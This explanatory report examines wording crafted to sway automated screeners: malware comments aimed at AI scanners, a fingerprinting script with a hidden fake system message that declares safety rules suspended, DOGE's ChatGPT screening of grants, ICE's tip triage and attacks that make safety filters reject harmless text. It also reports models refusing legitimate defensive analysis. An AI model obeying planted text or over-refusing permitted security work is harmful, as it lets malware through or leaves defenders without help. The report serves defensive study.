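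Socket added 23 package versions to the 37 malicious PyPI files it had already reported. It counted 471 affected items across npm and PyPI in the wider campaign. SC Media, a security news outlet, later put the total at 473 since 1 June.

The main malicious file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material on forbidden subjects, followed immediately by the disguised malware. JavaScript ignores comments, so this one could not affect the theft. Its position makes sense if the author expected a tool to read from the top and stop before reaching the malware.

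Socket says only that the comment "appears designed for AI-mediated analysis", but other security companies have found similar text in related malware, so it was very likely put there for AI scanners. According to ESET, StepSecurity found another prompt in the same broader campaign that told AI models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* also describes a sample from a recent wave of the Shai-Hulud worm with text for an AI above an otherwise ordinary payload.

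It is much less clear whether the comment worked. Socket says the model in a weak pipeline might refuse, become confused, or reach a verdict before it got to the malware, but doesn't name any product in which this happened.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is an anecdote reported by Tom's Hardware, in which a user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file and got a "Chat paused" message. The outlet called this unscientific and expected companies to configure malware scanners more carefully than a general chatbot. The anecdote doesn't support the outlet's other worry, that a programmer who asked a chatbot about the package might hear that it was safe, because a paused chat gives no verdict and gives the programmer some reason to be suspicious. The danger is greater in an automated pipeline, where there may be nobody watching when the model stops.

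Socket reports that its AI scanner correctly identified one of the malicious packages. In a comment under *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), a reader asked whether the scanner had therefore withstood the refusal trigger. The result probably doesn't show this, because the file with the trigger wasn't in the package. The package contained only a loader, a small program that searches the computer for the main malicious file and runs it.

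### Why ordinary detection still works

Socket says the comment does not defeat conventional security tools. Analysts can still use pattern rules, which look for sequences of text or bytes found in known malware. They can measure how random a file's contents look, which often exposes scrambled code, or unscramble the code and inspect it. They can also run the program in isolation and watch what it does. None of these methods depends on how a language model responds to the comment, so Socket considers the trick practical mainly against naive systems that put a language model first.

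Conventional tools can still miss malware. The attackers changed their delivery methods within days, and some of the changes were aimed at ordinary detection. In the research packages, they moved the code that started the malware into compiled files, where a reviewer who reads only the Python source would not see it. In the package with the separate loader, they left out the malicious file, so a rule that expects loader and malware to arrive together could miss it. The AI comment was an easy addition alongside several more substantial efforts to avoid detection.

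A misleading comment therefore does more damage when the language model decides which files other tools examine, because it can keep the file from reaching any of them. When the model only adds to the other tools' results, the defenders lose only what it would have added. Sarkar's cascade of compliance checkers failed in a similar way to the first arrangement, because the stuffed text never reached the better judge.

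### GuardBreaker and UAC-0099

ESET's main finding concerns UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group whose intentions are easier to judge. ESET found the trick in a script that the group used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. A comment in the script contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

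The request has nothing to do with what the script does, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for including it. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had also tried to detect analysts by checking whether the computer was running IDA, which they use to disassemble programs, or Wireshark, which records network traffic.

ESET suggests that UAC-0099 was accounting for an AI system in the target's defences. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show that the target had such a system or that the group knew of one. The group would have had the same reason to include the comment if it only thought an AI scanner was possible. ESET describes the attackers' aim and does not report that any scanner stopped at the comment.

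Refusals can obstruct real security work. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026 the main cloud language model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data during a breach. Talos cites the case as an example of how built-in safeguards increasingly block legitimate defensive tasks. The model's general safeguards caused this refusal, not a decoy like the one in the Ukrainian attack, but a deliberate decoy could plausibly have the same effect in some cases.

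### A fingerprinting script full of poisons

The clearest published refusals involve a script that may not be malware. Many websites "fingerprint" their visitors, for example by having the browser draw an image and measuring tiny differences that depend on the computer's software and hardware. For *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, veritas (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with an automated browser, collected the images their scripts drew, and traced one attractive image back to its script.

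Programmers who want to protect code often give functions meaningless names. This author gave some functions alarming names instead, including one that suggested the function calculated how much of a poison would make a water supply lethal. A commenter on Schneier's June post had already pointed out that variable names can be used the same way as code comments, because an AI reads them as text while the computer treats them only as labels.

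The script also contained a long string of invisible characters, which veritas decoded into a fake system message. The message declared all safety rules suspended and requested instructions on cyberattacks, tax evasion, biological weapons and drugs. It also referred to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and veritas thinks these references were probably there to stop Chinese models. The author placed similar text about self-harm and Taiwanese independence elsewhere in the script.

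An author who doesn't know which model will read a text can't know which subjects that model will refuse to discuss. The author can cover many subjects instead, which is cruder than testing on the target model but requires no access to it.

When veritas asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the script readable, explaining that the names seemed deliberately misleading, the model refused and cited safety risks around biological research. A second attempt with the Daybreak Blue setting switched on also failed. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, complied with the same request, so the political references evidently did not stop it.

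The text is certainly there, and almost certainly intentional, but its target may not have been an enforcement tool. Companies use fingerprinting scripts to tell people from bots, and bot operators want to know how those scripts work. The script's author could therefore have added the text to stop competitors or bot operators from using AI to reverse-engineer the script, which is the explanation veritas offers.

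One part of the script complicates this because, under certain conditions on a server, it opens files where programmers often keep passwords and runs a series of system commands, and veritas says that it seemingly executes malicious code. But it discards the files' contents, and one of its commands downloads a program from an address that works only inside a private network. This part could be another decoy, meant to make an AI classify the script as dangerous and stop helping, or a tool for someone's own servers.

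These refusals are better evidence of an effect than anything published about Hades or GuardBreaker, because veritas describes the request and names the models. But the test doesn't show whether the function names, the hidden message or something else caused the refusals. Repeating the request with one feature removed at a time could show which. The test also involved a researcher questioning a general-purpose model, not an automated scanner. The refusals delayed veritas, but veritas could see them and turn to another model, which an automated scanner might not do.

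The hidden message partly supports Fetterman's claim that such text must always be plaintext. The function names were in ordinary English, so anyone searching for them would have found them. But a search for suspicious English phrases would have missed the message in invisible characters until someone decoded it. Defenders can instead search for long runs of invisible characters, which are unusual. The claim that this text is always detectable is therefore probably close to true, if defenders look for more than plain sentences.

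### Why captured samples can't give a success rate

These cases don't show how often the comments work, because they include only samples that researchers caught. Suppose malware enters a collection only when a scanner catches it. A collection of 84 samples could then mean that attackers released 84 and the comments never worked, or that they released 840 and the comments worked nine times in ten, leaving 756 still unnoticed.

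Talos searches for text addressed to AI scanners, so its samples may include some that had already fooled a scanner elsewhere. Files also reach public databases from many sources, including people who are only testing a program. Whether a sample was captured therefore doesn't prove whether the trick worked. Because the search selects for this text, the collection also can't show what share of all malware contains it.

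Sample counts are also a poor measure of how many people encounter the malware. One widely encountered program can matter more than dozens that hardly anyone installs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the most widely encountered sample in its collection of AI-linked malware was a fake recipe app.

Calculating a success rate would require a record of every file a scanner processed, including those it passed, and a later way to find out which were malicious. Security companies have some of this information about their own customers. A simpler test could show whether a comment had ever worked. When a company discovers malware with such a comment that its AI scanner passed, it can rescan the file several times with the comment and several times without it. If the scanner usually passes the file with the comment and usually catches it without the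 comment, the comment probably caused the mistake.

Operators are likely to notice refusals sooner than false all-clears. They can count how often a model has declined to answer even if they don't know which files were malicious, but a false all-clear looks the same as a correct one until someone discovers the infection.

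## Court and agency records: grants screened for words

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for research, archives and exhibitions. In March 2025, officials from outside the agency searched its grants for certain words and asked ChatGPT about short descriptions of them. In early April they cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Scholars and museums that won NEH grants under President Biden had no reason to suspect when they applied that an AI might read about their projects, unlike the people who copied the FRUITSHELL comment, who suspected that an AI might read their files.

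The applicants wrote their proposals before this screening existed, so the case shows that the screening was sensitive to wording, but not that anyone manipulated it. It is still useful evidence because a lawsuit brought out the prompt, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people who used them. Manipulation is more plausible at the science agencies, where researchers now know that officials search for certain words and have started changing their wording.

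### Three screens at the humanities endowment

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects, as far as the law allowed. Judge McMahon, who decided the case in federal court in New York, describes what happened next at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

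NEH staff manually reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to the forbidden subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. The ratings alone did not cancel any grants.

Meanwhile, Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up inside the Executive Office of the President, had started a keyword search. Fox's spreadsheet had a tab called "Detection Codes", which listed terms such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". Fox ran the list against every grant description and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Fox admitted in testimony that these labels were subjective.

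Fox used ChatGPT to screen the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". Fox gave it each description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. ACLS, an association of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs, says there were 1,162 descriptions. Fox did not define DEI and testified to being unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

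ChatGPT had no written policy to apply here, unlike the LLM judges that platforms use. The phrase "at all" also meant that very little was needed for a yes. And because ChatGPT had to give its verdict first, the explanation could only justify that verdict.

Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, worked from the short descriptions in the spreadsheet and never opened the applications. ChatGPT therefore received a paragraph or less about a proposal that had gone through expert review, and a single phrase could strongly affect its answer.

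### What the answers depended on

The most widely reported answer concerned the High Point Museum in North Carolina, which wanted to replace old heating and ventilation equipment to preserve its collections better. ChatGPT answered yes. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, found the answer among the court exhibits. The table compares it with five others that McMahon discusses.

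| Project | Related to DEI? | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| New heating and ventilation for a museum | Yes | Better preservation gives diverse audiences more access |
| Whaling museum exhibit with a full-size skeleton | Yes | The experience would be "inclusive" |
| Recordings of Boston Pops concerts, 1958–1979 | Yes | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Yes | Contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
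| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | Recognises the contributions of Chinese American veterans |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | Focuses on veterans |

The heating grant is the best evidence of sensitivity to wording, because it can be compared with similar grants. Rogelberg counted 11 grants for heating and ventilation. ChatGPT flagged two of them, this one and a grant for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, whose request mentioned climate change. All 11 museums and libraries wanted similar equipment, so the difference probably came from what else the descriptions mentioned, such as access or the climate. It could also have been chance, which repeated trials with and without the extra phrases would test.

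(The comparison of the two veterans' projects is less useful here, although McMahon relies on it to show racial discrimination. Those projects differed in whom they were about, and an applicant could not have removed that difference without misdescribing the work.)

The whaling exhibit comes closest to a case in which a single word was the trigger. The museum had used "inclusive" in a list of adjectives describing the visitor's experience, and ChatGPT repeated the word in the reason it gave. The museum may well have chosen the word to appeal to earlier reviewers, since the NEH's governing law directs it to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars and institutions. A word that helped an application in 2023 could therefore count against the same project in 2025.

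It is harder to tell which words in the other descriptions led ChatGPT to label them DEI. In one case it restated the description of a project on the history of the plastics industry and added "#DEI". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is plausible but untested, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT answered no for nine of the heating grants. To the extent that it is true, wording the descriptions better would not have helped.

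A person with a spreadsheet also made this kind of error, working much like a keyword filter. The Advocate's *Former DOGE staffer says ChatGPT helped feds cancel grants mentioning ‘LGBTQ+’* quotes Cavanaugh's testimony about a series of public discussions on LGBTQ military service. Asked why the project had drawn attention, Cavanaugh answered, "Because it explicitly says LGBTQ."

### How much a "no" was worth

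Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets and combined its answers with the staff's ratings to produce a list of grants marked yes or no for DEI, each with a short "DEI Rationale". Fox sent the list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. McDonald objected that some of them showed no connection with DEI and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent out the termination notices under McDonald's name.

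The exact number of grants ChatGPT flagged is unclear. Rogelberg reports 1,057 out of 1,163, which would be 91%. (The total is one higher than the ACLS figure, perhaps because it includes the spreadsheet's header row.) But McMahon gives 1,057 as the number of grants that DOGE terminated as DEI-related. Since the final lists included grants that NEH staff had flagged, ChatGPT's own share could be lower.

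Judging by the figures, ChatGPT's answer mattered less than the publicity suggests. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. If 1,057 of the cancelled grants had a DEI label, about 420 did not, which means DOGE cancelled roughly nine in ten of the grants without a label. Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. DOGE cancelled grants without the label because it also wanted to cut spending and distrusted anything awarded under Biden.

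An applicant who had somehow foreseen the prompt and written around it would therefore have gained little.

### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out context, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government also could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a rationale and kept the grant. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a court filing.

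The government also argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech, that cutting waste and rewarding merit were legitimate aims, that McDonald had made the final decisions, and that the dispute belonged in the court that handles contract claims. McMahon rejected these arguments too. The argument about subsidies has some merit for future grants, and McMahon accepts that a new administration may set its own lawful priorities. But Congress had told the NEH to support many of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying, and had given DOGE no power over the grants.

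On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had acted without legal authority. The order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices but does not require it to pay the money immediately. It also establishes, at least in this court, that officials who adopt an AI tool's classifications are responsible for them.

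McMahon considered ChatGPT's accuracy irrelevant to the constitutional claims and did not rule on it. The result would have been the same if ChatGPT had identified DEI perfectly, because the government would still have been penalising a viewpoint.

### Word lists at the science agencies

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across science and engineering, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, have relied on keyword searches. The records described here don't show either agency asking a language model a question, as Fox did. An applicant can get past a keyword filter by deleting the listed words, but a language model may still flag something that is on no list, as ChatGPT did with the Roman laws.

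The lists came out in a lawsuit by University of California researchers. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026), a summary of a Higher Ed Dive article, reports that agencies confirmed in court documents that summer that they had cut grants for projects that expressed, or were presumed to express, disfavoured viewpoints. The agencies also confirmed that they had relied heavily on keyword searches to find those projects.

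The NSF used by far the most keywords of the four agencies involved. It told the court that it had taken them directly from a 2024 report in which Senator Ted Cruz accused the agency of politicising science under Biden. The report's hundreds of search terms for DEI included "injustice" and "prejudice" but also "institutional", "historically", "minority" and "traumatic". Many of these are ordinary technical terms, so a search for them would match a study of traumatic brain injury, a physics paper on minority carriers in semiconductors, and any proposal that mentions the institutional review board that approves research on people.

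NIH used a shorter list that included "workforce diversity" and "health equity". These phrases are more specific, so they should produce fewer absurd matches. NIH also searched for "various permutations" of each, which makes a match harder to avoid by changing word endings or word order.

A senator's office had published the terms on the NSF list before the agency used them to cancel grants, so an applicant could find them without a leak or trial submissions. The applicant only had to guess that the agency would adopt them.

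The legal status of these terminations is less clear than that of the NEH's. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about cancelled grants to University of California researchers, which appears to be part of the same dispute, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Declining a case is not a ruling on its merits, so the decision leaves open whether an agency may select grants by keyword.

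### A tool whose list the staff have not seen

NIH now also searches grants that it has yet to pay out. *Highly problematic for a thousand reasons*, a May 2026 Government Executive article, relies mainly on an unnamed program director at one of the agency's institutes. Since the start of the year, staff there have had to certify that applications and progress reports contain none of the words that a "text analysis tool" looks for. A grant with a flagged term goes into a spreadsheet, and someone has to deal with it before NIH releases the money. The program director did not know who makes the final decision.

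Nobody gave the staff the list of words, so the program director and some colleagues have compiled their own from terms that caused trouble before, including "gender", "racism", "climate change" and "vaccine acceptance". Jenna Norton, an NIH employee who has publicly criticised the agency, named partly different terms, including "latinx", "lived experience" and "social determinants of health".

These are crowdsourced trigger lists, and like other lists built from pooled outcomes, they may include some harmless words. Unusually, the people compiling them work for the agency. They see many more outcomes than a single applicant does, but they still can't see how their employer's tool works.

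The health department, which oversees NIH, denied that a list of banned words exists, Inside Higher Ed reported in December 2025. Taken literally, the denial is compatible with everything above, because a search term is not banned if a grant containing it can still go ahead after someone writes a justification. But for a researcher who needs the money by a certain date, a word that reliably causes delay may be nearly as harmful as a banned one. In its own statement to Government Executive, NIH did not mention words and said it uses long-standing review processes to check compliance with laws, policies and program priorities.

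### Rewriting by hand and by machine

The agency asks for some of the rewriting. The program director gave the example of a progress report that mentions "diverse perspectives". Either the staff member writes a justification for "diverse", or the researcher changes the phrase to something like "various perspectives". The project stays the same, and the staff member and the researcher both know why the word changed.

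Universities have begun to automate this screening. *GrantCheck* (Shi, Oztekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at UMass Chan Medical School that works from a dictionary of 238 sensitive terms. Most of the terms came from an appendix to what the paper calls "Senate guidelines", probably the Cruz report. The school added others, such as "vaccine hesitancy", after reports of cancelled grants, and its faculty council and executive committee approved the list.

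GrantCheck combines a keyword search with a language model. The keyword search finds each listed term and copies out the sentence around it. The language model then proposes an alternative, and the keyword search checks it, in effect testing the new wording against an unofficial copy of the agency's filter. If the alternative contains a listed term, the researcher sees a message that no safe alternative exists.

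Shi and colleagues tested GrantCheck on five documents in which experienced grant staff had marked terms. Everything it flagged was a genuine match (precision 1.00), but it found only 73% of the marked terms (recall 0.73). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.84, against 0.72 for the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The recall is surprisingly low for a program that looks words up in a dictionary. GrantCheck may have missed variants because it matches whole words and fixed phrases exactly. If so, it would also have trouble with NIH's permutations.

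The test measured agreement with the school's own dictionary, not success with any agency, so it doesn't show that a cleaned proposal is more likely to get funding. The 25 faculty and staff members who tried GrantCheck found it easy to use, giving it an average of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. That suggests there is demand for such a tool, but it doesn't show how many proposals researchers have changed.

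### When a word disappears from funded research

Suppose the share of funded abstracts that mention "health equity" fell from 20% one year to 10% the next. Any of three changes could produce that fall. Researchers might have changed only their wording and be doing the same work under another name. They might have moved to other subjects. Or they might be proposing the same work in the same words while the agency turns more of them down.

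Rewording, a change of subject and a change in selection each require different data to detect, and a count of words in funded abstracts cannot distinguish them. Successive descriptions of one continuing project can reveal rewording, provided that someone checks whether the planned work changed too. Detecting a change of subject requires experts to classify projects by what the researchers will do, ignoring the vocabulary. Detecting a change in selection requires the rejected applications, which agencies do not normally publish.

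The evidence from NIH can be sorted in the same way. "Various perspectives" is new wording for an unchanged project, although it is a single example from one unnamed employee. GrantCheck is a tool for rewording, and its authors say they want to help researchers avoid dropping topics. The lists staff compiled could lead to either response, since a researcher who sees "vaccine acceptance" on one may find a synonym or study something else. The program director fears, without offering figures, that the screening will push the agency towards supporting narrower research, which would mean a change in what researchers propose or in what the agency selects.

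The cancelled grants at the NEH, the NSF and NIH are clear cases of selection by the agency, since the researchers had changed neither their words nor their plans. Government Executive also cites a 24% fall in science agencies' spending on project grants between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Word searches may have contributed, and The New York Times has linked NIH's text scans to slower awards. But so much else changed at these agencies in 2025 that the fall is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

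### When rewording becomes deception

A researcher who writes "various" because a filter flags "diverse" is manipulating the filter, but it would be odd to call this deception, since readers learn the same thing from either sentence. At NIH, the agency's own staff may ask for the change.

Applicants can argue more broadly that a word list flags work the policy allows, such as research on traumatic brain injury, and that avoiding a false alarm helps the agency too. Shi and colleagues describe their tool as ensuring "compliant communication rather than topic avoidance", and point out that delays can interrupt studies of cancer prevention or infectious disease. The NEH ruling gives applicants another argument, because it shows that the criterion behind a search can be unlawful. But a researcher who rewords a proposal before any court has ruled is only guessing that the criterion used to screen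 it is unlawful.

The agency's best reply applies to cases where the criterion is lawful. An elected government may decide to spend less on a subject, and it can do that only if it can tell what proposals are about. If the policy concerns a topic and the keywords are merely a way of finding it, swapping in synonyms defeats the policy even when every sentence remains true. It is hard to call this "compliance", because the project complies no better than before. Rewording also takes so little effort that the filter will end up catching mainly people who have not heard about it, as the theory of strategic classification predicts. Those people are more likely to be at small institutions than at a medical school with its own software.

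Both arguments are reasonable, and which one applies depends on what the change hides. Three invented edits to a proposal on vaccination among Black mothers show the range:

- The researcher replaces "health equity" with "differences in vaccination rates between groups". This is at least as informative as the original, and arguably clearer.
- The researcher replaces "Black mothers" with "selected patients". No sentence is false, but reviewers can no longer tell whom the study will recruit, which they need to know to judge the science as well as the policy.
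- The researcher states that the study no longer compares racial groups, and compares them anyway. This is a lie, and it would be one if no software were involved.

The second edit is harder to judge. A fair test is whether an official who later compared the proposal with the completed study would feel misled about something the agency was entitled to consider. By that standard, the edit is usually deceptive unless the full proposal names the group and only the short public abstract is vague. Even then, other scientists who search abstracts by keyword may never find the study.

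Agencies could remove much of this ambiguity by asking direct questions on the application form, such as whether a study compares racial groups. An applicant whose study does would then have to say so or lie, and one who merely wrote "diverse perspectives" could truthfully answer no.

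## Tip lines and user reports: text written to get someone flagged

Grant applicants change their wording to keep their own work from being flagged, but people who send tips to an agency or report posts to a platform are writing about someone else. Some of them want that person flagged for no good reason. Others have no particular target and just want to exhaust the reviewers.

*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) classifies the ways people misuse reporting systems. A "weaponized" report harms a private individual, as in swatting, where a caller invents a serious crime so that armed police confront the victim. A "poison" report is a false one that staff believe, which makes it harder for the agency to recognise true reports. An "exaggerated" report comes from someone with a real complaint who overstates its urgency to get priority. Overloading relies on the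 volume of reports and works even if staff believe none of them.

Many of these writers lie, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of wording. A tool is working properly when it puts a false claim that a neighbour is holding a child captive at the top of the queue, because nobody can tell from the text that the claim is false. But if a complaint about unpaid overtime ranks just as high because its author used the vocabulary of child trafficking, the tool is responding to trigger terms.

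Accusers also differ in how much of the text they control. An informant writes the whole tip, but someone who reports a post usually can't edit it, and can only choose a category, add a comment if the form allows one, and recruit other people to report it too. The accuser's wording therefore probably matters more on tip lines, and the number of reports more on platforms.

### How ICE sorts its web tips

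US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a language model to process tips from its website since 2 May 2025. The main public source is *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the AI inventory of ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list. DHS expects this to help staff identify and act on tips in urgent categories more quickly. The data-analysis company Palantir supplied the system, which uses commercially available models with no extra training on agency data.

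The summary is always in English, whatever language the informant used. Analysts can click a button to translate a fuller description of the alleged violation. Until they do, those who can't read the original rely on the model's summary of it.

According to ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), an official notice about the tip form, human specialists search government databases, write reports and refer leads to the responsible office. These searches should expose some false tips, such as those about a person who doesn't exist, but they are less likely to clear a real person who has been falsely accused. ICE estimated that 515,358 people submit tips, which would be about 1,400 a day if the figure is annual, as such estimates usually are. At that volume, the order in which staff read tips matters.

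DHS's inventory entry omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the tool, including the model's name, instructions, error rates and test results. It also describes no safeguard against manipulative text. DHS says the summary helps analysts understand a tip before they review the details, which implies that people read at least some tips in full. DHS doesn't say whether they also read every tip that the model puts in a less urgent category.

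DHS rated the tool "not high-impact", which exempts it from the strictest federal rules. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For high-impact uses, agencies must test the tool before deployment, monitor it for harm and offer appeals, among other duties listed in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

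When the queue is crowded, the tip tool's recommendations can determine which tips anyone reads in time. That weakens an argument DHS could reasonably make, that the tool only makes recommendations to the people who decide. FedScoop found that DHS has used this argument for most of the 46 active tools that it first presumed to be high-impact and then exempted.

An informant can learn a little about the system from outside. ICE's web form has a menu of suspected violations, which may resemble the model's list of categories. Informants can also test their wording on commercial models, and these tests are more realistic because ICE's model had no extra training. But they would have to guess which model ICE uses and what instructions it receives. ICE also doesn't tell informants what happened to their tips, so a manipulated tip would be close to a no-query attack. No public case shows anyone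 manipulating this system through wording.

### A forged threat

CBS News' *Wisconsin man gets 16½ years in prison for forging threats against Trump* describes a false accusation that reached immigration officers by letter. Demetric Scott, in jail for stabbing Ramon Morales Reyes, wrote to officials in Morales Reyes's name and threatened to kill the president. Scott wanted the authorities to deport Morales Reyes so that the stabbing case would collapse. They detained Morales Reyes in May 2025, and the homeland security secretary published his photo with an excerpt from one of the letters.

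Investigators later determined that Morales Reyes couldn't write in English and that the handwriting wasn't his. Scott admitted writing the letters. Morales Reyes got out on bond in June, but he still faced deportation when Scott went to prison in 2026.

The letters misled people, and nothing in the case suggests that an AI tool was involved. The letters' language and handwriting exposed the forgery, but a web tip has no handwriting, and an analyst who read only its English summary wouldn't see which language the informant had used.

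### Flooding a hotline

In April 2017, ICE opened a phone line for VOICE, an office for victims of crimes committed by deportable immigrants. Opponents flooded it with calls about space aliens. CNN (2017) reported that callers faced long delays or couldn't get through.

An ICE spokesman denied that the calls had disrupted the line. Internal emails obtained by The Verge in 2018 contradicted him, according to a later update to Snopes' *Immigrant Crime Hotline Stalls After Barrage of Prank 'Alien' Calls* (2017). The emails recorded more than 16,400 calls in a day, of which staff answered about 260. The Week's *People are dialing Trump's illegal immigrant crime call center* reports that more than 2,500 of the roughly 4,600 calls VOICE accepted in its first five months were "commentary or unrelated".

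The flood of calls worked without deceiving anyone, because an operator who hears about a UFO knows the call is worthless but has already spent time on it.

Other callers were apparently serious. BuzzFeed News found that many reported people who, by the callers' own account, were in the country legally, and whose offences were "at best dubious". They were trying to persuade human operators, and the logs of their allegations don't show that anyone believed them.

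Laufer and Grupen converted 5,164 of the VOICE call logs into embeddings and grouped similar logs together. The spam was easy to distinguish from the true reports, and it was longer and covered more subjects. Within each subject it was fairly uniform, which suggests that callers had coordinated.

That last finding partly reflects the method. The researchers seem to have labelled spam by quickly reviewing the groups, which would catch UFO sightings but not a plausible lie. They warned that language models might let campaigners submit large numbers of reports that resemble true ones. They had GPT-3 in mind in 2022, and current models can write varied and convincing reports far more easily.

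The Daily Dot reported in 2025 that social media users were also urging one another to overwhelm ICE's newer tip systems, both the phone line and the web form. This is evidence of their intent but doesn't show any effect on the software. In January 2025, a rumour spread that ICE had paused its tip line because so many people were reporting Elon Musk. PolitiFact (2025) rated this false, though a recorded message did mention unusually high call volume.

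### Organised reporting on platforms

Users of social platforms have been filing false reports for at least a decade. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes people who misused a harassment-reporting tool run by the advocacy group Women, Action & the Media. Some acted alone, others acted in groups, and some used scripts. They were trying to fool human reviewers, who evidently saw through the reports they classed as false, so these examples are mainly failed attempts.

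*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a case study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where celebrities' fans publicly organised mass reports of critical posts to get them taken down. This is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show whether the reports misled a person, a simple rule or a model. A rule that hides any post after a fixed number of reports would be the easiest to exploit, because the fans would only need to send enough reports, which could all have the same wording.

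In the survey behind *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents raised concerns about the abuse of flagging. They wanted platforms to check that each flag came from a human and not from a political campaign. Their answers don't measure how common the abuse is.

The best counter-evidence comes from Yahoo Answers, a site where users answered one another's questions and human inspectors checked every abuse report. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that the number of reports each user made or received correlated closely with the number that inspectors upheld. Most reports were therefore probably honest, even though reporting was easy and false reports carried no penalty. However, a small group organising false reports might not show up in a site-wide average, and a report that fooled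 an inspector would have counted as valid.

None of these sources documents a language model acting on a false report because of its phrasing.

### Making a filter reject harmless text

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed that inserted text can cause false positives in AI safety filters. They tested filters that decide whether a chatbot should answer a request. Their simulated attacker slipped a short string into other people's harmless questions about subjects such as mathematics and programming, for example by tampering with a template that the victim's software used. The table gives the share of requests that the filter or chatbot refused when the string was at the end.

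| Target | Attacker knew the model's weights | Attacker could submit trial requests | Attacker prepared the string on Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | – | 65.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 52.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 15.5% | 0.7% |

The strings were often only a few words long. They worked better on short requests than long ones, and usually better in a fixed position than a random one. Against Llama Guard 3, they still worked when the researchers banned a list of toxic words, so a filter that looks for such words would miss some of the strings.

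The last column is the most relevant to an informant, who can test a string on one model but not on the target. A string prepared on Llama Guard 3 caused its close relative to block about two-thirds of harmless requests, but caused GPT-4o to block almost none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning made GPT-4o more resistant, but they didn't test this, and GPT-4o is not usually classed as a reasoning model.

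These results show that attackers can engineer false positives, but they may not predict how a tip line would respond. The filters looked for dangerous requests to a chatbot, while ICE's model summarises and categorises allegations. An informant's task is also easier in one respect, because an informant can write the whole accusation coherently, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker had to hide a string inside someone else's text.

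Text can also tie up the AI reviewer. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that a single crafted document could make a safety model reason for a very long time, delaying other work that relied on the same system.

### How 200 reports can crowd out the urgent ones

An invented example shows what false positives do to a queue. An agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are urgent. Its tool flags 90% of the urgent reports and 2% of the other 9,900:

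0.90 × 100 + 0.02 × 9,900 = 90 + 198 = 288.

Staff have time to read 300 reports, so they read everything the tool flags, including 90 of the 100 urgent reports.

Now someone adds 200 false reports, worded so that the tool flags 90% of them. That adds 180 flags, for a total of 468. If staff pick 300 of these at random, the number of urgent reports they can expect to read is

90 × 300/468 ≈ 58.

About 32 urgent reports that staff would have read now go unread, on top of the ten that the tool missed anyway. The false reports make up less than 2% of everything the agency received.

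| Reports added | Share the tool flags | Total flagged | Urgent reports read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 288 | 90 |
| 200 in ordinary wording | 2% | 292 | 90 |
| 200 crafted | 90% | 468 | 58 |
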